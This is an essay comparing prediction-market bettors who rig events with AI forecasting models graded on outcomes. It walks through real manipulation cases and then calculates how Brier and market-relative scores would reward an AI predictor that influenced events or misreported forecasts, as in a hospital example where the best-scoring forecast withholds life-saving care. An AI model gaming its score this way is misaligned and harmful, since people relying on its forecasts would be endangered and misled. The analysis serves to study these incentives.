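# What outcome manipulation by bettors implies for AI predictors scored on outcomes

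## What do a bettor who fixes an event and an AI scored on its forecasts have in common?

Outcome manipulation means changing the event that a bet or forecast is about, or the measurement that settles it, to gain from the result. It is a familiar problem in sports betting, where a player can take money to lose. Online markets now let people bet on politics, company announcements and much else, and some bettors may influence the results.

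Developers have begun to train AI models on forecasting questions and to rank them by how closely their forecasts match what later happens. An outcome-scored predictor is an AI system that developers train, select or pay on that basis. Like a bettor, it does better when the event turns out as it forecast. Writers on AI noticed this some years ago. The forum post *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* starts with a short story about a forecasting system that is built to maximise accuracy and ends up interfering with the world. The post then gives real-life examples of the same problem, including bettors with a reason to make unlikely things happen.

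### Contracts and settlement

Much of this betting takes place on prediction markets, online exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket where people trade yes/no contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026) describes the standard contract, in which "yes" pays $1 if the event happens before a set date and nothing if it does not, and "no" pays the reverse. When "yes" trades at 60 cents, people commonly read the price as a 60% chance, because anyone who thought the true chance was 70% would expect to gain 10 cents on each contract and would keep buying until the price rose.

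At settlement, the exchange declares whether a contract's outcome is yes or no, based on a named source such as an official count or a weather station. It pays traders according to that declaration, so a bettor who can't change a city's temperature may still profit by heating the weather station's thermometer.

### Three kinds of conduct

People who complain that someone "rigged" a prediction market may mean quite different things. The differences are easiest to see in invented cases.

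- Outcome manipulation: a councillor buys "yes" on the closure of a library and then casts the deciding vote to close it.
- Price manipulation, which is trading to move a market's odds without changing the event: a trader buys heavily on a snowstorm, pushes the price from 30 to 50 cents, and sells to the people who followed.
- Insider trading, which is trading on confidential information, typically in breach of a duty: a clerk who has seen tomorrow's unemployment figure bets on it tonight.

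The snow falls or doesn't, and the unemployment figure stays what it was. Only the councillor has changed anything that the contract is about.

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) makes much the same distinctions, but treats interference with settlement as a separate category. That makes sense for an exchange operator, because catching a crooked referee takes different evidence from catching a crooked settlement committee. For comparing bettors with AI predictors, interference with the event and interference with settlement belong together, since in both cases the cheat gets a better result by changing what the record will show.

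The law also separates insider trading from manipulation. According to the law firm Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures and similar contracts, lists the misuse of confidential information apart from fraud and manipulation. But one person can be guilty of both, and the councillor knows better than anyone how the vote will go. In *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, Chakraborty and Das (2014) give the example of a congressional staffer who knows more than the public about a coming vote and can also sway it. They add that markets sometimes get their value from such people. Kalshi handles the overlap by barring anyone with any influence on an outcome, however slight, from trading on it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

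Price manipulation has the best experimental evidence because researchers can test it without harming anyone. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 markets on Manifold, a site where traders' winnings go to charity. They randomly assigned each market to a bet that raised the price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. Other traders reversed part of the shift, fastest in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move. A follow-up using a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

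A determined trader can distort a market's odds for a long time. This gains the trader nothing at settlement, when the exchange pays $1 or nothing based on the outcome, whatever the earlier price. To benefit, the trader has to sell before settlement or have another reason to want the false price. Shifting the odds likewise doesn't change the score of an AI model graded against the final result, unless the odds themselves change the event. Outcome manipulation is therefore the form of cheating that matters most for such a model.

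### When fixing an event pays

Economists were studying outcome manipulation well before the present boom. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, modelled markets that a company might use to guide its own decisions, and worked out how much manipulation to expect and what it would do to prices. For a single bettor the calculation is short. Nechepurenko's version, slightly simplified, says that influence pays when

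contracts held × rise in probability > cost of influence + chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose an event has a 20% chance and "yes" contracts trade at 20 cents. A bettor buys 10,000 of them for $2,000. If the bettor does nothing more, the expected payout is also $2,000, so the bet breaks even on average. If the bettor can raise the chance to 60%, the expected payout becomes $6,000. Influencing the event is therefore worth $4,000 (10,000 contracts times a rise of 0.40), before the cost and risk of doing so. The purchase price doesn't affect this figure because the bettor paid it either way.

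If the influence costs $1,000 and carries a 5% chance of a $50,000 penalty, the penalty adds $2,500 on average. The total cost is then $3,500, and the scheme makes $500 on average. If the chance of the penalty is 10%, the total rises to $6,000 and the scheme loses money. With only 1,000 contracts, the influence is worth $400, which doesn't cover its direct cost.

A larger bet can make manipulation more worthwhile, because the gain grows with every contract the bettor holds, while a bribe to one goalkeeper costs the same whatever the size of the bet. Nechepurenko proves that, when the cost of influence is fixed, borrowing money to bet more makes influence worthwhile in more cases. The result can reverse if large positions attract attention or if buying the contracts drives up their price, which Nechepurenko counts as a further cost. In the example, paying an average of 25 cents instead of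 20 would cost an extra $500 and eliminate the whole margin.

The dollar figures above are made up, and reliable real ones are hard to find. Nechepurenko declines to rank sports, politics and company news by how cheaply someone could fix them, arguing that such a ranking needs evidence about particular events. The condition also covers only whether manipulation would be profitable, not conscience, and many people who could profit presumably never consider it.

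### Scores that reward honesty

A forecaster can have a stake in an event without holding any contracts. The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where yes counts as 1, no counts as 0, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it does not.

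The Brier score is an example of a proper scoring rule: a formula for grading probability forecasts under which an honest forecast earns the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the event. A little algebra shows why. If the true chance is q and the forecaster reports p, then

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q. If the true chance is 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 90% or 50% gives a worse expected score of 0.25.

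All of this assumes that the forecaster can discover q but not change it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. A forecaster who can influence the event can change q, and so can also get a good score by making the forecast come true.

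A forecaster can influence an outcome without scheming to do so. A performative prediction is one that changes the thing it predicts because people or systems react to it, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers down other roads. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised case from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever the published chance of a large outbreak is above one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then leads to a small outbreak, and any other forecast leads to a large one, so no published probability would turn out correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls a forecast that stays correct once published a fixed point, and treats reaching one as the aim of honest reporting.

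In some prediction markets, a bettor is a scored forecaster. These markets use a market scoring rule, under which an automated dealer pays each trader the amount by which their trade improves the score of the market price. Suppose the market uses the Brier score and a trader moves the price from 50% to 80%. If the event happens, the Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.04 and the trader earns 0.21 (in whatever unit the market uses). If it doesn't, the penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.64 and the trader pays 0.39. Chakraborty and Das model this kind of market with two players who may trade and then vote on the outcome. If the first player to trade pushes the price above 50%, that player does best to vote yes, whatever they privately believe.

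### Which AI predictors are meant

Most of these systems are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, used to answer questions about the future. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and places its systems on a scale of agency. The least agentic models read a question and output a number, while more agentic systems search for evidence, call other programs and revise their view over many steps. It helps to distinguish four cases, though one system can belong to more than one of them.

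In replay training, a model learns by forecasting events that were already over. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project by Turtel and colleagues that trained a fairly small model on 110,000 closed Polymarket events, rewarding it for better Brier scores. Researchers supplied background information with each question, so the model did no searching. Nobody has to write an answer key for this kind of training, and *Future-as-Label* (2026), from the company Lightning Rod Labs, builds a method on this by using event outcomes as the labels.

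Live training asks a model questions that haven't resolved yet and rewards it after the event. FutureWorld does this on a daily cycle. At 8:00 p.m. the system collects questions due to resolve the next day, such as "Will the highest temperature in Dallas be between 84-85°F on April 18?", and the model must search the web at least once before answering. At 8:30 the following evening, the system looks up the results, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three openly available models forecast better after successive rounds. In each cycle, the event is still open for about a day after the model makes its forecast.

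A forecasting agent with tools can act before it answers. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model tools to search and read news articles and run its own code, then trained it on 1,028 Polymarket events at several dates before each one closed. Its error on a test set fell from 0.731 to 0.626, measured by a form of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers. The questions had already closed when the agent trained on them, and its search tool returned only articles available by the date in question, so it could not affect the events. Ye and colleagues also prove that such a forecaster can fall short in just two ways, by missing evidence or by misreporting what the evidence supports. The proof does not account for changing the event, which is impossible with closed questions, so it would not cover an agent that could send messages or place orders while a question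 was open.

The closest match to the human bettor is an agent that trades with money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, with a decision every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their stake. The paper says that real markets supply a ground truth that "cannot be gamed", which is true only while the trader cannot influence the events. That condition held in the study because the agents could only trade, search the web and keep notes. *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the investing app Public lets customers deploy agents that trade Kalshi contracts. These agents have far less freedom than the ones in *Prediction Arena*, because the customer approves a plan that then runs as fixed code.

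### The question in terms of the condition

Xu and colleagues list feedback between deployed forecasts and the outcomes being forecast among the problems that still need methods. The bettor's condition gives a way to break that problem into parts, by asking which of its terms change, and by how much, when a trained system takes the bettor's place. A trading agent holds contracts as a person does, although the profit belongs to whoever runs it. A model graded by Brier score holds no contracts, and any one event is a small part of its average score over hundreds or thousands of questions. A bettor usually has to pay for influence, whereas a model that many people consult might influence an event just by answering their questions. Fines or prison, which are the penalty for a human, have no obvious meaning for a set of trained parameters.

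## When has changing the event paid for human bettors?

Public evidence about outcome manipulation comes mostly from bettors who were noticed, so it probably over-represents careless ones. But it supplies real figures for a calculation that has so far used only invented ones.

### A thermometer at a Paris airport

In early April 2026, Polymarket settled its bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris using one weather station, run by the national forecaster Météo-France at Charles de Gaulle Airport. The station's readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that the temperature on 15 April had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling when it went from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time.

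A Polymarket user named xX25Xx bet $119 that 18°C would not be the day's high and made a profit of $21,398, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those figures imply a price of just over half a cent for a contract paying $1, so other traders must have been almost certain that 18°C would be the high. Euronews (2026) reported that on 6 April a user made almost €30,000 by betting on a high above 21°C when the consensus was 18°C.

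The long odds made such a small stake worth the trouble. At that price, $119 buys about 21,500 contracts, whereas at 50 cents it buys 238. A bettor who could raise the chance of an upset from almost nothing to one in ten would gain about $2,000 on average at the lower price. If the guesses on online forums are right, changing the outcome took only a trip to the airport with a hair dryer or a lighter, though nobody has confirmed either guess.

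People outside Polymarket raised concerns about the readings. Traders and independent meteorologists questioned them on a French weather forum. Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather company HD Rain, reported them to Météo-France. He monitors that station because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out based on weather conditions there. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the jump and the winning bet was 20 times the user's typical wager.

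Météo-France's technicians inspected the station, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the data. Polymarket did not answer reporters' questions, but on 19 April it began settling its Paris contracts on readings from another airport, Le Bourget. The same weakness remained because the bets still depended on a single site. The user deleted the account.

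In late April the police were still investigating, and reports from that time mention no suspect or charge. In July the French gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*). The order does not establish who, if anyone, heated the sensor.

Hallali also pointed out that pilots and air traffic controllers use the same readings for takeoffs and landings. The bettor's condition counts only the bettor's own cost of influencing the event, so a scheme can be profitable for the bettor even if it endangers many other people.

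### A player, a politician and a song

Some sports bets are easy to manipulate because bookmakers take bets on one player's statistics as well as on who wins. In early 2024, people could bet that Jontay Porter, a little-used player for the Toronto Raptors basketball team, would fall short of a set number of points or rebounds. A player can make that happen alone by leaving the game. Porter left one game in January after about four minutes and another, on 20 March, after three. The National Basketball Association found that he had told a bettor about his health before the March game, and that another associate had then staked $80,000 on a combined bet on his poor performance. The bet would have paid $1.1 million.

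The bookmaker thought the bet looked odd, froze it and never paid. The league banned Porter for life, and he later pleaded guilty to a federal fraud charge. Porter did fall short as planned, but the size of the bet exposed the scheme, because few people have a reason to put $80,000 on a reserve player's rebounds. The Paris bet was less than a hundredth of that size, and the temperature readings exposed it.

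George Santos, a former US congressman, had even more control over the event he bet on. According to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), he traded that February on contracts about whether he would attend the State of the Union address, although the exchange bans trading by people who can influence an outcome. He also made public statements about his plans, some of them false or misleading, which moved the prices of contracts he meant to buy. He made $17,839.57, and Kalshi later expelled him and imposed a penalty of about four times that amount. Although Santos could easily decide the outcome, much of the misconduct in the notice is price manipulation, which a person in his position can repeat with each new statement until the contract settles.

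The Spotify case is less clear. "Earrings", a song by Malcolm Todd, had spent weeks in the top five of Spotify's daily US chart when its plays rose about 70% in a day, taking it to No. 1 on 29 June 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity* (2026) reports that Spotify then removed more than 500,000 streams that it did not believe came from genuine listeners, and the song fell to No. 4. Kalshi had already used the inflated figures to settle a market of about $3 million on June's most-streamed song, and had paid the winners. Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* reports that traders had put Todd's chances below 3% before the surge, so a bet on him at that price paid roughly 30 times its stake.

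The accusation against other Kalshi traders came from Caleb Davies, who bets on Spotify's charts himself. The Next Web (2026) reports his calculation that the odds of such a jump by chance were one in 77 octillion, which is what a bell curve gives for a move of 11.24 standard deviations. Songs sometimes take off suddenly for reasons a bell curve doesn't capture, so the figure shows little more than that the jump was very unusual. Spotify's conclusion that bots produced a large share of the plays is stronger evidence, but it doesn't identify who paid for the bots.

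People also use fake streams for purposes other than betting. In 2023, Spotify removed tracks uploaded through the music app Boomy after detecting artificial streaming. According to Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams*, the claim that Kalshi traders bought the plays for "Earrings" "remains only an accusation". There is no suggestion that Todd or his team took part.

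### The last ten seconds of a Bitcoin contract

Single incidents like these rarely show whether manipulation pays on average. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies thousands of repetitions of the same bet, a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start, and nothing otherwise. A new window opens every five minutes, day and night. A public blockchain records every trade and the account, or wallet, behind it.

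When the contract launched on 12 February 2026, it settled on a single reading of a price feed that combines many cryptocurrency exchanges and stays very close to the price on Binance, the largest exchange. Someone holding "up" contracts could therefore buy Bitcoin on Binance just before the close to try to lift the reading above the threshold. In a typical window, about 105,000 contracts traded on Polymarket, against $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. The Binance market was thirty times larger, but the push had to last only a moment, and in the median window the price of Bitcoin moved by less than 0.07% from start to finish.

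Dai and colleagues found several traces of such pushes. After Polymarket launched these contracts, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window was about 50% larger than before. About a tenth of the price move in those seconds then reversed within the next ten, which had not happened before the launch. If the buyers had been acting on news, the price should not have reversed. Both effects were larger in the 6% or so of windows where the result was still open, with "up" trading between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end. In those windows, the jump in the imbalance was about 3.9 times as large as in others, and a quarter of the price move reversed.

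To find the windows most likely to contain a push, Dai and colleagues divided the imbalance on Binance in each window's last ten seconds by the typical ten-second imbalance earlier in that window. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 windows, as manipulated. In each of these, the final imbalance was at least 16 times the typical level. The measure uses neither the contract's price nor its result. Of the labelled windows, 44% fell on weekends, when thin trading makes Bitcoin easier to push, compared with 27% of the others.

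They then compared how often the underdog won in two groups of windows: those with a late burst against the favourite, and normal ones.

| Traders' confidence in the favourite, ten seconds before the end | Underdog wins after a burst against the favourite | Underdog wins in normal windows |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

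In the bottom row, late bursts overturned about a third of the results that traders had treated as nearly certain. An underdog contract that costs 5 cents and wins 34% of the time returns almost seven times its price on average.

The table doesn't prove intent, though. Heavy selling lowers a price whatever the sellers' motives, so bursts against the favourite would cause some extra upsets even if nobody behind them held a contract. It is also puzzling that, in the windows where traders were at least 90% confident, 300 bursts went with the favourite and 304 against it, since pushing a near-certain winner gains almost nothing. Some of the windows that Dai and colleagues call manipulated probably contain only ordinary trading. The stronger evidence of intent is that the bursts began with the contract, partly reversed, and were largest where they could change the result.

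Dai and colleagues also estimated who made the money. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the labelled windows and made at least $2,000 from them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 qualified. Together they made $8.2 million in the labelled windows, or about $5,100 per window, and roughly broke even in the rest. In the labelled windows, ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell, lost $0.6 million. Market makers tend to withdraw their offers when a close result approaches.

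Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the wallets were selected for winning, so some of the $8.2 million must be luck. The wallets' breaking even elsewhere doesn't rule out luck, because lucky traders would show roughly the same pattern. The total is best read as a rough estimate of what likely manipulators earned from one contract in 56 days.

The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold many "up" contracts loses money if Bitcoin rises, and can offset that risk by buying Bitcoin. These purchases could unintentionally push the price over the line. Dai and colleagues argue that there is almost nothing to hedge once one side is nearly certain to win, because small moves in Bitcoin then barely change the contract's value. Yet late bursts overturned the result in these windows a third of the time. They also found that market makers' exposure builds up steadily during a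 window, while the matching purchases on Binance don't appear until the end. Hedging therefore can't explain the whole pattern, though it may account for some of the late trading in close windows, where market makers carry real risk.

### What changed when Polymarket averaged the price

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On 30 July Polymarket announced it would stop settling on single readings. From 14 August the five-minute contract settled on the average price over 60 seconds, so a burst confined to the last ten seconds could move the settlement price by only a sixth as much.

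The change had a large effect on results. In the 79 days before it, late bursts against a favourite at 90% or more succeeded 27% of the time, while the upset rate in normal windows was 0.7%. In a 79-day period afterwards, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%. For the later period, Dai and colleagues measured traders' confidence 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging began. The extra late trading in close windows also disappeared.

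Profits also fell after the switch. The same rule for spotting manipulators picked out 921 wallets in the 79 days before it, and these made $7.4 million in the labelled windows. In the later period they made $8,000. Only 323 of them were still trading the contract, although those wallets traded in more windows each than the group had before. Dai and colleagues found little evidence that traders had begun spreading their purchases over the whole minute.

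The drop from $7.4 million to $8,000 overstates the effect of averaging, because any group chosen for its winnings in one period will tend to do worse in the next. The upset rates don't have this problem, and they fell almost to the normal level. After the change, 6.2% of windows still had a late burst large enough for the manipulated label, down from 10.3%, even though pushing was no longer profitable. This supports the suspicion that some bursts were not manipulation.

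A longer contract also helped prevent manipulation. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contracts settled on the same kind of single reading and had launched earlier, yet trading on Binance rose by only about 7% as they closed, and the price move didn't reverse afterwards. Dai and colleagues explain this with a model in which ordinary trades gradually carry the price away from its starting point. The longer the contract runs, the less likely the price is to finish close enough to the line for one push to decide the result. As the number of trades grows, that chance falls towards zero, and the manipulator's expected profit falls too.

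Their model also implies that a manipulator does best by acting only some of the time. If market makers on the Bitcoin exchange come to expect a late attempt to push the price, they treat late orders as uninformative and barely move their prices, so the attempt has less effect.

### When the traders also decide the outcome

Manipulating Bitcoin's price costs money because the trader has to buy at one price and later sell at another, whereas influencing the outcome is free in Chakraborty and Das's voting game.

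The two players, Alice and Bob, each have a private opinion of yes or no. The market price starts at 50%. Alice trades first, knowing the probability that Bob will trade after her. Then both vote, and the contract pays the average of their votes, which is 1 for two yes votes, 1/2 for a split and 0 for two no votes. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes his honest opinion.

Suppose the market rewards traders by the Brier score and Alice raises the price to 70%. She will now vote yes. Bob can join her by raising the price to 100% and also voting yes, which earns him 0.09 (0.3 squared), or spoil her bet by returning the price to 50% and voting no, which earns him only 0.04 (0.2 squared). He does better to join. If Alice had raised the price to 80%, joining would earn Bob 0.04 and spoiling would earn him 0.09, so he would spoil her bet and she would lose 0.09.

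Bob's two choices are worth the same to him at 75%, so Alice stops there. Bob completes the move and they split the profit, 0.1875 for her and 0.0625 for him. They don't need to communicate, and Bob's vote doesn't depend on his own opinion.

Chakraborty and Das call this outcome collusive, and it depends on how likely Bob is to trade. If he probably won't, Alice does better to estimate his honest vote and trade on that, so her price carries real information. But even a small chance that he will trade can make collusion the better plan. In one of their examples, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob privately favours yes, and she does better to collude unless his chance of trading is below about 5%.

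When Bob does trade, the final price matches the result exactly, because he knows how both of them will vote. This market would look excellent if judged by its accuracy, even though the players changed the result to fit the price.

The model predicts that people will act to make their bets pay off whenever they have the power to and lose nothing by it. It leaves out the reputations and consciences of real committee members, most of whom have less than half the votes. Chakraborty and Das describe it as a worst-case analysis. They also exclude contests such as large elections, where one person has very little effect.

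### What made manipulation pay

The Paris contract settled on a reading from one station, and the Bitcoin contract on a reading at one instant. This is why a contract on Bitcoin, one of the world's most heavily traded assets, was open to manipulation, while a slightly different Bitcoin contract was much safer. Bettors sometimes try to influence a person instead. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

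A dollar buys more contracts on a long shot, as in Paris, than on an outcome priced near 50 cents, but making the long shot happen usually takes a bigger change in the event. In the Bitcoin data, late bursts raised the underdog's chances by 24 percentage points when the contest was nearly even and by 33 points when it seemed decided, when the underdog's contracts were also far cheaper.

Weak monitoring mattered as much as how easily bettors could change the event. In the Paris and Spotify cases, the people who raised the alarm, including rival bettors, were already watching the numbers for their own reasons, and Kalshi had paid out by the time Spotify removed the streams. The Porter scheme failed because the bookmaker checked before paying. Such a check catches large stakes more easily than long odds. The winning Paris bet of $119 would have passed almost any limit on size and was unusual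 only by the standards of the user who placed it.

### How rare manipulation seems to be

Known cases are few compared with the amount of betting. The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026) describes documented cases of outright fraud as rare, but warns that streaming markets look especially exposed because fake plays are cheap and easy to buy. In professional sport, which has a longer record, Sportradar, a company that sells betting monitoring to sports leagues, flags a little over a thousand suspicious matches a year out of several hundred thousand, or well under 1%. The true rate could be higher, since the company can count only what its methods catch.

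The sums are also small compared with the whole market. Dai and colleagues estimate that manipulators made $8.2 million in profits over two months, and they cite a combined trading volume of about $24 billion for Kalshi and Polymarket in April 2026 alone. But they could find those profits only because Polymarket's trades are public, and similar conduct would be much harder to see elsewhere.

The largest events are somewhat protected, because a bettor would need an enormous, and so conspicuous, position before trying to change the result made financial sense. Someone holding 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 if a candidate wins a national election gains an expected $1,000 for each percentage point they add to that candidate's chance of winning. Campaigns spend millions trying to do the same thing.

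## What would an AI predictor gain by changing the event?

To a bettor, every extra percentage point of probability is worth the same. To a predictor graded by Brier score, an extra point has a different value, which can be negative. This arithmetic gives only the size of the reward for a predictor that could change the event, not whether training would teach a model to pursue it.

### Any predictable result will do

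An honest forecast removes the error term from the expected Brier score. For an event with chance p, this leaves

expected Brier score = p(1 − p)

For a toss-up this comes to 0.25, the worst expected score for an honest forecaster. If the predictor can raise the chance to 95% and reports 95%, its expected score falls to 0.0475, an improvement of 0.2025. Lowering the chance to 5% and reporting 5% gives the same improvement.

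The councillor who bought "yes" on the library's closure gains only if it closes, whereas a predictor asked about the same library would gain just as much from keeping it open as from closing it.

More generally, raising the chance from p to p + d improves the expected score by

d × (2p − 1 + d)

with d negative if the chance falls. For a toss-up this is simply d². A push of 5 points then earns 0.0025, and a push of 45 points earns 81 times as much, where a bettor would gain only nine times as much. Small pushes pay much better on an event that is already likely. Raising an 80% chance to 85% earns 0.0325, while lowering it to 75% costs 0.0275.

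The easiest way for a plainly scored predictor to gain is therefore to push events toward the outcome that is already more likely. The Paris bettor instead pushed toward an outcome that traders gave a chance of just over half a percent. A forecaster who agreed with the traders already expected a score of about 0.0055, so heating the thermometer could have improved that score by no more than that amount. It was worth $21,398 to the bettor.

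Once the predictor has submitted a forecast that it can't withdraw, it is no longer indifferent between yes and no. After reporting 70%, for example, it scores 0.40 better if the answer is yes than if it is no. Like a bettor, it now has a stake in one result, though it is the result it already thought more likely.

### A score measured against the market

Developers often want to know whether a model's forecasts add information beyond market prices. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested 12 models on 230 closed Polymarket events, and all 12 did worse than the market's prices on the same dates. The best model averaged 0.546 against the market's 0.498 on the version of the Brier score for questions with several possible answers, where lower is better. Zhang and colleagues defend grading by profit on similar grounds. They argue that winning on a contract bought at 20 cents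 shows that the model was right where the crowd was wrong, while winning on one bought at 99 cents shows very little.

One simple way to put this into a score is to take the market's Brier penalty and subtract the model's. Call the market's forecast m. If the true chance is p, the market's expected penalty is (p − m)² + p(1 − p), and an honest predictor's is p(1 − p). The difference is

expected gain over the market = (p − m)²

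If the predictor can't affect the event, the subtraction doesn't change which report is best, because the market's penalty is the same whatever the model reports. If it can, the subtraction greatly changes what it gains by doing so. The term p(1 − p) drops out, so certainty in itself adds nothing to the score, and only distance from the market's forecast counts. If the market's forecast is 95%, making the event certain scores 0.0025 and preventing it scores 0.9025.

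The table compares the three kinds of stake, using the earlier example of an event that starts with a 20% chance and a price of 20 cents.

| New chance after influence | Bettor with 10,000 "yes" contracts | Predictor with a plain Brier score | Predictor scored against the market's 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | loses $1,500 | gains 0.1125 | gains 0.0225 |
| 60% | gains $4,000 | loses 0.08 | gains 0.16 |
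| 95% | gains $7,500 | gains 0.1125 | gains 0.5625 |

The middle row shows the scheme that was worth $4,000 to the bettor. It lowers the predictor's plain score, because an event with a 60% chance is harder to predict than one with a 20% chance. But it raises the market-based score, and a complete upset raises that score far more.

Once the model has submitted its forecast, its position is exactly like a bettor's. If the model reports r and the market is at m, its score relative to the market equals the profit on 2(r − m) "yes" contracts bought at a price halfway between r and m. With the market at 20% and the model at 60%, this is 0.8 of a contract at 40 cents, which earns $0.48 if the event happens and loses $0.32 if it doesn't. A negative number of contracts is a bet on "no". Before submitting, the model can gain by causing the event or preventing it, but it can gain more from the outcome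 the market considers less likely. At m = 50%, the possible gains are equal.

Scoring against the market also rewards price manipulation, because a predictor that could push the market to a wrong price before the grader recorded m would gain without changing the event.

Forecasting errors reduce the gain. If a model reports r when the true chance is p and the market price is m, its expected gain over the market is (p − m)² − (r − p)². For the models in *Forecast-Dojo*, the second term evidently outweighed the first. Such a model loses to the market on average if it only forecasts honestly, so influencing the event would be worth more to it than to a better forecaster. The *Forecast-Dojo* questions had already closed, so no model could have influenced the outcomes.

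### The most accurate forecast in a hospital

Sometimes a predictor can change the event just by publishing its forecast, without the further action needed in the cases so far. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of one type die 90% of the time without the extra care and 20% with it. The predictor only reports a number, r.

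If r is above 70%, the patients get the care and 20% die, so the expected Brier score is (r − 0.2)² + 0.16. This improves as r falls toward 70%, but it stays above 0.41. If r is 70% or lower, nobody gets the care and 90% die, so the expected score is (r − 0.9)² + 0.09. This is lowest at exactly 70%, where it equals 0.13.

| Forecast | Extra care | Deaths per 100 patients | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
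| 20% | no | 90 | 0.58 |
| 70% | no | 90 | 0.13 |
| 71% | yes | 20 | 0.42 |
| 90% | yes | 20 | 0.65 |

The best-scoring forecast is the highest one that still withholds the care, and 70 more patients per 100 die under it than under a forecast one point higher. It also isn't honest, since it understates the risk by 20 points. No honest forecast exists here. A forecast of 90% leads to the care that makes it wrong, much as happened with the outbreak forecast in Boeken and colleagues' Covid-19 example.

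Hudson notes that a model trained by small corrections towards the observed death rate would not settle at 70%. When it forecast above the threshold, few patients would die, and training would lower the forecast. When it forecast below the threshold, most would die, and training would raise the forecast again. The 70% forecast comes from a predictor that takes account of its own effect on the hospital.

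A predictor can still gain by changing the event if it gives two forecasts, one with the care and one without, and the hospital chooses between the options. Neither forecast depends on the choice, but the hospital can check only the forecast for the option it takes. If the predictor honestly reports a 90% risk of death without care and 20% with it, the hospital provides the care and the expected score is 0.16. If the predictor instead reports 90% without care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds the care, 90% of patients die, and the score improves to 0.09. The false 95% doesn't hurt the score because nobody receives the care. Hudson's remedy is to make several predictors compete.

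The score favours the option with the more predictable outcome, whether or not that option saves more patients. If the care cut mortality to 5%, the honest pair of forecasts would score 0.0475, and the most accurate predictor would also save the most patients. The example is also stark because a rigid threshold makes the decision. Doctors who saw patients rated at 70% dying 90% of the time would presumably stop trusting the forecasts.

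### Why proper scores favour extreme odds

Other proper scoring rules have the same feature. Oesterheld and colleagues start from a 2007 theorem by Gneiting and Raftery that, under any proper rule where higher scores are better, the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the event's probability. This means that the function's graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.

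A report of 70% earns one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Its expected score is the average of those two numbers, weighted by the event's true chance, so it plots as a straight line against that chance. Every other possible report has its own line. Under a proper scoring rule, the honest report has the highest expected score, so the honest forecaster is on the highest line at each true chance. Those highest points form a curve that bends upwards towards 0% and 100%.

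So if several different forecasts would each come true once published, any forecast that lies between the others scores worse than at least one of the outer ones. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the made-up formula for how they react, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each turn out exactly right. The table applies the Brier score to that formula and adds the best forecast at either end.

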